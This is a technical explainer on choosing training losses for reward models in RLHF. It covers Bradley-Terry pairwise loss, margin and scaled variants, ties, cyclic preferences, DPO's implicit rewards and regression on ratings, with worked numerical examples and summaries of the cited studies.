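# Choosing a training loss for reward models: sequence losses, pairwise classification and regression

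## What a reward model is trained on and used for

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for most of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness, clarity and a sensible tone, and because people are too slow and expensive to judge every response a model produces in training. People, or language models standing in for them, judge a sample of responses, and the reward model learns from these judgments to score the rest. Developers then use the scores to improve another language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several responses.

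The meaning of a reward model's scores depends on the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Two reward models trained on the same judgements with different losses can rank responses identically but give them very different scores.

Take the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" and three responses that a labeler has rated from 0 to 4:

| | Response | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ice is less dense than liquid water, because freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice that takes up more room. | 4 |
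| B | Because ice is less dense than water. | 3 |
| C | Because ice is colder than water. | 1 |

The ratings imply that A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. But the ratings can't be recovered from those comparisons, because ten different sets of ratings on this five-step scale, including 2, 1, 0, give the same three results. Keeping only the comparisons discards the information that B is a decent answer and that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. How much that matters depends on how far one trusts the labeler's numbers.

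### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next one. At each position it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is a logit, and it can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

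Suppose the text so far is "Ice floats because it is less" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "dense", "heavy" and "cold", with logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

With only two options, $a$ and $b$, the softmax shrinks to the sigmoid of their difference:

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \sigma(a-b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

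A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference, so 5 against 3 gives the same probability as 102 against 100. The inverse of the sigmoid turns a probability $p$ into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log odds or "logit", which is why people also call the number that goes into a sigmoid a logit.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. The loss is $-\ln 0.844 = 0.17$ if the next token is "dense" and 3.17 if it is "cold". The loss is zero only when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears 0, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small ones.

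The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The negative logarithm of that product is the sequence loss, which equals the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives it as the ordinary objective of language-model training. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a text with probability 0.36 and a sequence loss of 1.02. A low loss means that the model assigns the text a high probability, but the text may still be a bad answer. Response C is wrong, but it is short and fluent, so a language model may well assign it a higher probability than A.

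### Turning the model into a scorer

Before it computes any logits, the network produces a hidden state at each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Its final layer maps the hidden state to the logits. To build a scalar reward model, developers take that layer off and put on one with a single output:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ and $b$ are parameters learned in training. If the hidden state had three entries, (0.5, −1, 2), with $w$ = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and $b$ = 0, the score would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6. The last token is used because the model reads from left to right and has processed the whole prompt and response only at that point. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, describes a small added layer of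 this kind as the most common implementation.

A reward model can be much smaller than the model whose outputs it scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used reward models with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion. This saved computation, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

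The meaning of a score, such as 1.6, depends on the training loss, because the new layer has no scale of its own. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists other criticisms of this design: a single number gives no reasons, and retraining a text predictor as a scorer can distort what the network learned earlier and make it less reliable on unfamiliar data. Generative reward models don't add this layer and instead give their judgement as text.

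### The kinds of label

The usual label is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Labelers can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) split the label equally between the two responses when a labeler judged them tied, and discarded pairs that a labeler could not compare. They used comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

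As Lambert points out, though, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the response it was compared with. If C were paired with "Because ice is made of air", C might well be chosen.

Labelers can also record how strongly they prefer one response. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the labeler has to pick one. In the ice example, the labeler might rate A slightly better than B and much better than C. Most developers reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training, so they don't use the strength of the preference.

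A rating scores a single response. Ouyang and colleagues collected many ratings, including a 1 to 7 score for overall quality and yes-or-no labels for faults such as made-up facts. They used these to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model on rankings. Ratings convert easily into pairs. The UltraFeedback team, whose dataset is widely used, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If A is rated above B and C, it is paired with one of them.

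For mathematics and code, a program can often mark a response right or wrong by checking the final answer. On the ice question, A and B would be marked right and C wrong, so the marks would not show the difference between A and B. Individual steps of a solution can also be marked right or wrong. A thumbs-up from a user is also a yes-or-no label, but its meaning is much vaguer, since the user may have liked the tone.

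A label can also be a written critique, such as "Temperature does not decide what floats; density does." Unlike the other labels, a critique includes the reason for a judgement. It suits reward models that write their verdicts, but there is no obvious way to use it in one that outputs only a number.

These labels are all noisy. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every labeler independently picks the better response with the same probability $p$ on every pair, two labelers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72.6% agreement implies a $p$ of about 0.84. Under that rough assumption, a reward model that always scored the better response higher would still disagree with about one label in six, and a loss that pushes the model towards certainty on every pair would partly fit it to labeling mistakes.

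Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a serious collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and many teams use labels from other language models instead. The errors then come from those models rather than from people, but the labels have the same form.

### What the scores are for

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. The result depends only on which response to that prompt scores highest, so a reward model that scores three responses 4, 3 and 1 selects the same one as a model that scores them 0.2, 0.1 and −7.

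Filtering training data, also known as rejection sampling, begins in the same way. The policy generates responses (Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more per prompt as typical of successful runs), and the reward model scores them. Developers then fine-tune the policy on either the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the five best overall takes two from one prompt and none from another, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting the best overall makes sense only if scores are comparable across prompts. Training on preference pairs doesn't guarantee this, because each pair compares responses to the same prompt.

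Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the heaviest load on the scores. In the form that Ouyang and colleagues made standard it has three steps:

1. People write good responses to prompts (about 13,000 prompts, counting those for training), and the developers fine-tune a language model on them with the sequence loss.
2. Labelers rank the model's responses to other prompts (33,000), and the developers train a reward model on the rankings.
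3. The fine-tuned model, now the policy, answers a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The third step does not maximise the score alone. Its core objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

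where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a response that has become about 150 times more probable than at the start pays a penalty of 0.5 points. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. As the policy changes, it produces responses less and less like those that the labelers saw, and the reward model, as Pan and colleagues put it, has to extrapolate.

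Here the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the best policy, which let Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written responses averaged zero. But doubling every score makes the same $\beta$ restrain the policy half as much. And if a reward model scores A far above B because of a trivial difference, training will push the policy toward that difference.

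### How comparisons became the default

Before the pairwise loss was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues used it in training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The reward model learned to predict these picks with a cross-entropy loss based on Bradley and Terry's (1952) statistical model of paired comparisons. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

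*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended reward learning from human comparisons to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's style. The summarization models needed 60,000 and copied whole sentences from the source, which the labelers liked, possibly because they were relying on simple rules of thumb. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one, then used that logit as the reward for PPO to maximise. This is an odd use for a number fitted to predict a choice, but it worked well enough that Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions. Labelers preferred their largest model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

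Current practice is more mixed, and harder to determine because the companies that make the leading models no longer publish their full training recipes. According to Lambert, as of September 2026, programs that check answers have replaced reward models in much of the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while reward models are still used for tasks that no program can check. DeepSeek R1's last training stage combined the two. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Generative reward models have become common, though Lambert still ranks them behind scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, where the pairwise loss remains the usual choice.

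The right loss depends on the labels and on how the reward model will be used, so the usual choice may not suit a given set of labels. Someone with ratings of 4, 3 and 1 for three responses can train on them directly, convert them into three pairwise comparisons, or split them into right and wrong, and each option has its own loss. The intended use matters because scores of 4, 3 and 1 and scores of 9, 8.9 and −5 work equally well for picking the first of three responses as the best, but they differ greatly as rewards to maximise.

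## Training on comparisons between two responses

The usual loss for preference pairs rests on a guess about how people choose. Suppose every response has a true quality, a number $r$ that nobody can observe. A labeler forms an impression of each response, which equals its quality plus some error, and picks the response that makes the better impression. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what this assumes. If the errors are $b_1$ and $b_2$, response 1 wins when

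$$r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b_2 - b_1 < r_1 - r_2$$

So the probability of a win is the probability that the difference between the errors stays below the difference in quality. The last assumption is that this difference between errors follows the standard logistic distribution. It looks like a normal bell curve with heavier tails, and the probability of a value below $t$ is exactly $\sigma(t)$. This gives

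$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

which is Bradley and Terry's model. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve and an older model, Thurstone's. Sun and colleagues put the preference for the logistic version down to a better fit and easier mathematics, so there is no deep psychology in it.

Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

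$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

Lambert gives both forms because both appear in the literature. They are the same function.

Training on comparisons between two responses is binary classification. The label is which response won, the logit is the score difference, and the loss is the cross-entropy. With the output layer $r = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$, the bias $b$ cancels and the difference is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the last hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. If the hidden states stayed fixed, training would be logistic regression on the difference between them.

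People associate the Bradley-Terry model with ranking sports teams, which each play many matches. On a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a score for that response alone. Sun and colleagues explain that the method can still work because the network predicts the score from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. They also prove that, under smoothness conditions and with fixed features, a neural network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as the number of pairs grows.

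### One pair, worked through

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives response A in the ice example a score of 1.2 and response C a score of 0.4, and the labeler chose A. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.690$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.690 = 0.371$.

The gradient of the loss is the rate at which it changes as the scores change. For the chosen score it is

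$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = \sigma(r_c - r_r) - 1 = -0.310$$

and for the rejected score it is +0.310. Training moves against the gradient, so this pair pushes A up and C down with equal force. The force equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. If a step of 0.1 times the gradient acted directly on the scores, they would become 1.231 and 0.369, and the loss would fall to 0.352. (In practice the step changes the network's parameters, and the scores of many other responses move too.)

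If the labeler had chosen C, the loss would have been 1.171 and the force 0.690. A label that contradicts the model therefore pushes more than twice as hard as one that agrees with it, whether or not the label is a mistake. This is useful when labels conflict. If labelers choose A 84% of the time, the rough reliability estimate derived earlier, the opposing forces balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of 1.66. In principle, then, the gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other.

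The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, adding 10 to both leaves the probability, loss and gradient unchanged. Because the loss doesn't fix a zero point, a score of 1.2 on its own doesn't show whether a response is good or bad.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the answers to the ice question score 11.2 and 10.4, while two poems written for another prompt score 2 and −1. The loss would be the same if the poems scored 102 and 99. It therefore doesn't correct a reward model that gives high scores to everything about physics. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with one network representing all of them. Sharing a network probably keeps the constants from varying wildly, but anyone who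 filters training data by taking the highest scores across prompts is relying on that.

One remedy is to collect comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt, and they see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of making them share one. Comparing across prompts does make the labeler's task stranger, because it can involve judging, for example, whether an explanation of ice is better than a poem.

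### Rankings of several responses

When a labeler ranks several responses to one prompt, the pairs overlap: with four responses, each one appears in three of the six pairs. Lambert reports that shuffling such pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated makes the reward model overfit. The remedy in the original instruction-following work was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and average their losses:

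$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses. The averaging also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the training.

Another option is to model the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices. The first choice is the best of all the responses, and each later choice is the best of those that remain. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that A comes first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 0.665$, and the probability that B then beats C is 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. As in Bradley-Terry, the scores have no fixed zero, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

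### Using the strength of a preference

The plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Two variants account for the strength of the preference, written as a number $m$. In both, $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

The developers of Llama 2 put the strength inside the sigmoid, as a margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

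In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put it outside instead, as a weight:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

The labelers marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and these labels became 1, 2 and 3. For the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 1 gives a loss of $-\ln \sigma(-0.2) = 0.798$, and scaling the loss by 3 gives $3 \times 0.371 = 1.113$. The table also shows the size of the gradient on each score and includes the case where the gap has grown to 3.

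| Loss | Loss at gap 0.8 | Push at gap 0.8 | Loss at gap 3 | Push at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.371 | 0.310 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.798 | 0.550 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.305 | 0.900 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Scaled by 3 | 1.113 | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.142 |

When the score gap is 0.8, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 push about equally hard. When the gap is 3, the margin loss pushes harder, with a force of 0.5, the same as the plain loss when two scores are equal. To get a low margin loss, the model has to score a "much better" response well over 3 points above the other. The scaled loss has the same shape as the plain one, so it doesn't require any particular gap. Wang and colleagues compare scaling to showing the model the strongly preferred pairs several times.

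The difference is clearer when labels conflict. Suppose labelers choose A over C 84% of the time, and every label, including the mistaken ones, says "much better". The scaled loss is still lowest at a gap of 1.66. The margin loss is lowest at about 4.4, where the sigmoid of the gap is no longer the probability that a labeler prefers A. Using the margin also assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is worth one point of log odds. There is no particular reason it should be, so the size of the margin is another setting to tune.

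Neither variant has become standard. The Llama team dropped the margin in Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark comparison, however, the scaled loss beat both the plain and margin versions.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties. If two responses are equally good, the model can at most predict a 50% chance of winning for each, and a label of chosen or rejected can't represent that.

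One way to keep ties is to split the label equally between the two responses, as Christiano and colleagues did. For the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss becomes $0.5 \times 0.371 + 0.5 \times 1.171 = 0.771$. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 when the scores are equal, so training on this pair moves them closer together, with a gradient of magnitude 0.190 on each score.

It is more common to avoid ties or discard them. Wang and colleagues gave their labelers no option for "equally good", so that they would look harder for differences. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. In 22% of the samples, the rounded average was zero because the labelers disagreed about a small difference. The team excluded these samples from training, which was sensible because such labels are mostly noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues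 (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, similarly filtered labels from a language model judge. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the comparison and kept only labels that were consistent and not tied. They then trained a scalar reward model on about 103,000 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

This cleaning removes pairs that people can't separate, which are evidence that the differences between their responses don't matter. Without them, a reward model gets little direct training to score such responses alike. The remaining pairs also make labelers look more decisive than they are, which justifies larger gaps between scores. In Wang and colleagues' data, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between labelers, rose from 0.489 before the filtering to 0.878 after it. The higher figure describes only the pairs that were kept, and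 a policy in training will produce many responses that people can't separate.

### Cyclic preferences

A single score per response also rules out cycles. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Groups of people don't always behave that way, even when each person does. Suppose three labelers care about different things and rank three responses as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
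- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which gives every comparison a probability of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicted the true probability of two-thirds for each winner would reach 0.637. More data doesn't close this gap, because no set of scores gives a loss below 0.693.

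*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model in place of the Bradley-Terry one. A model can represent a cycle of preferences if it gives each response two numbers, $(u, v)$, and sets the logit for response 1 beating response 2 to $u_1 v_2 - v_1 u_2$. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the logit, as it should. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next, and the last beats the first, with a probability of 0.70.

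But the cycle leaves best-of-N sampling with no best response to choose. Reinforcement learning with a reward would also have to change, because it needs one number per response to maximise. A developer who stays with single scores is in effect averaging over the labelers' disagreement. That may be acceptable if cycles are rare in the data, but it is less acceptable when the labelers fall into groups with different tastes.

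### Scores that keep growing

For a pair with consistent labels, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. It is 0.371 at a gap of 0.8, 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair without changing any ranking.

Conflicting labels would stop the gap from growing, as in the example where it settled at 1.66, but most pairs have only one label. A large enough network can fit each label separately, including the mistaken ones, and keep widening the gaps for as long as training continues. The size of a gap then depends partly on how long the developers trained the model. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

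The gap is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, so it can grow through the output layer or through the hidden states. Hong and colleagues argue that the loss makes the lengths (norms) of the hidden states vary too much, and that this variation is the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. If a batch held only the scores 1.2 and 0.4, shifting them to 0.4 and −0.4 would remove the penalty and leave the gap at 0.8.

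The penalty also sets the zero point of the scores at roughly the batch average. It is less clear why the penalty should limit the growth of scores, because 5 and −5 also sum to zero. The team says it restrains extreme scores, and the case for the penalty is mostly experimental.

In those experiments the team used an existing reward model in place of human judgement, so they could compare every score with a known answer. The plain Bradley-Terry model's rank agreement with that answer (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.705 on new prompts. It fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models that had not supplied training data. The regularised model had the highest agreement in all four conditions they tested, which ranged from familiar prompts and response sources to new ones of both kinds. Among the other ways of limiting the growth that they tried, a hinge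 loss, which sets a hard limit, sometimes beat the plain loss. Normalising the hidden states to remove their lengths did worse in every condition, so the lengths apparently carry some useful information.

The team then trained a policy with each reward model. Both policies kept raising the score they were trained on. But in the second half of training, the stand-in's score stopped improving for the policy trained with the plain model and continued to rise for the other. We would expect this if the plain model's highest scores were partly an artefact of the loss.

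Results on real preference data are more mixed. RM-Bench is a benchmark that sorts pairs of responses by difficulty, and the responses in its hard pairs differ in subtle ways. At the strongest setting of the penalty, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on the hard pairs better predicts how well a policy turns out. If that holds, the gain on the hard pairs is worth the loss on the easy ones.

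*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the same overconfidence by building the score from a sparse set of components and treating the score as uncertain. Noisy labels then produce fewer sharp peaks for a policy to exploit. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between score and response length fell from 0.488 with the plain loss to 0.123. Length is a typical shortcut, since it separates many training pairs but has little to do with quality.

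### The same loss without an output layer

The Bradley-Terry loss works with any score computed for a response, not only the output of an added layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes the score from the language model's own probabilities.

The idea follows from the RLHF objective, which rewards a high score and penalises distance from the starting model. For a given reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

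$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores anything that is the same for both responses. The missing zero, a nuisance elsewhere, is what makes DPO possible. Training minimises

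$$L = -\ln \sigma\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

and the result is a policy that is also a reward model, an implicit one. Its reward for a response is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has lowered that response's sequence loss.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the sequence loss of the chosen response from 40 to 36 and raises that of the rejected one from 30 to 34. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.4, so the gap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371, as in the first example. Yet the rejected response is still about seven times as probable as the chosen one, because its sequence loss is 34 against 36. The implicit reward depends on how much the sequence loss has fallen since training began, so an implicit reward model can rank a pair correctly and still be more likely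 to generate the worse response.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have an output layer, using the same starting models, data and loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately. One suggested reason was that they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. The team tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network of points that visits each one exactly once and returns to its start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but did not produce a single correct route, so the need to learn to write good answers can't be why implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less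 accurately.

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. For an explicit model with fixed hidden states, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta \, g \; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the push from the first example (0.310 for that pair). The score rises if the new response's hidden state resembles the chosen one's more than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should benefit too.

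For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the new response contains the same tokens, because the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1. Suppose training favours "Ice is less dense than water" by making "is" more probable after "Ice". This makes the alternatives less probable, including "has", so "Ice has a lower density than water" can lose reward.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models did so for only about 2% of pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit models almost always prefer the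 paraphrases that disagreed.

With ordinary data, the difference is smaller and doesn't always favour the explicit models. The team trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH), and measured accuracy on three kinds of test. After chat training, the reworded tests were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. After mathematics training, they were a different set of mathematics problems, which the team counted as a shift in wording.

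| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do better when the wording changes, as the theory predicts. But after training on chat, the implicit models are ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The "poor" in their title therefore holds only for some tests. Their proofs also assume fixed hidden states, and the strictest one covers only single-token responses, although the experiments trained all the parameters on full responses. The results favour explicit models for scoring a changing policy's outputs, because a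 policy that learns to phrase things differently produces the kind of change in wording that hurts implicit models.

A reward model with an output layer can still be sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) shows a leading explicit model reversing its ranking of two responses after a change of only a few words. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy from rewording on one set of difficult chat pairs, and it helped against other kinds of rewording too. When such models were used to improve a language model's outputs, those outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs obtained using a normally trained reward model.

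## Training on ratings and labels of single responses

When a labeler has rated a response on its own, the simplest loss is the squared difference between the reward model's score and the rating $s$:

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

Suppose the reward model gives response B in the ice example a score of 2.2, and the labeler rated it 3. The loss is 0.64 and the gradient is 2 × (2.2 − 3) = −1.6, so training raises the score.

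Squared error fixes both the zero point and the scale of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss only partly determines. A score of 3 means a rating of 3 on every prompt, so a developer who filters training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts has some basis for comparing an explanation of ice with a poem. The scores also stop growing, because squared error penalizes a score above the rating as much as one equally far below it.

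But the scores also depend on how each labeler uses the scale. If a harsh labeler gives response A a 3 and a lenient one gives response B a 4, the reward model learns to rank B above A, even though either labeler would have picked A in a direct comparison.

### The average rating

Suppose several labelers have rated the same response, and the average of their $n$ ratings is $\bar s$. The average loss splits into two parts:

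$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r - s_i)^2 = (r - \bar s)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

The second part is the spread of the ratings, which doesn't depend on the score. The first part is zero only when the score equals the average rating, so training moves the score toward that average. Most responses have only one rating, but the network can't distinguish every response, so it learns the average rating across responses it can't tell apart.

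If three labelers rate a response 4, 4 and 0, a reward model trained with squared error learns to predict the average, 2.67, though no labeler gave a rating within a point of that. Two labelers thought the response excellent and one thought it worthless, perhaps after noticing a made-up fact, but the model learns that it is fairly good. The mean squared error at 2.67 is still 3.56, all of it from the spread of the ratings. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) derives squared error from the assumption that ratings scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, which describes 4, 4 and 0 poorly.

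Outlying ratings also have a large effect under squared error. If the current score is 3.5, a rating of 4 raises it with a gradient of magnitude 1, while a rating of 0 lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 7. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on each score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the model is.

Averages and comparisons can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose the same three labelers rate a second response 3, 3 and 3. Its average is higher, so regression ranks it first. But two of the three labelers gave the first response a 4, and if they choose in line with their own ratings, the first response wins two comparisons out of three. The Bradley-Terry loss would put it 0.69 points ahead. Both results are valid, but only the average reflects how much the third labeler disliked the first response, since the comparisons record only that one labeler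 in three preferred the second. For a medical chatbot the average seems the better guide, because a response that one reader in three finds worthless probably shouldn't be given out.

### One output per attribute

Many rating datasets ask for several ratings of each response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The output layer then has one output per attribute, all computed from the same last hidden state, and the loss averages the squared errors:

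$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(w_k \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b_k - s_k\big)^2$$

Selection and reinforcement learning still require a single number, so developers take a weighted sum of the outputs. Suppose the model predicts 3.8 for helpfulness, 3.9 for correctness and 2.4 for verbosity on response A, and 3.0, 3.9 and 0.8 on response B. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, A scores 3.36 and B scores 3.20. Changing the verbosity weight to −0.4 lowers A to 2.88 and B to 3.04, so B ranks higher.

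Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models of this kind from 40 different language models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of multi-attribute ratings. To find the weights, they tried a grid of values in steps of 0.05, including negative values, and kept the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. Some of a regression model's accuracy on a benchmark of pairs may therefore come from choosing the weights on pairs rather than from training on ratings. They also note that models of this type have topped RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, more than once.

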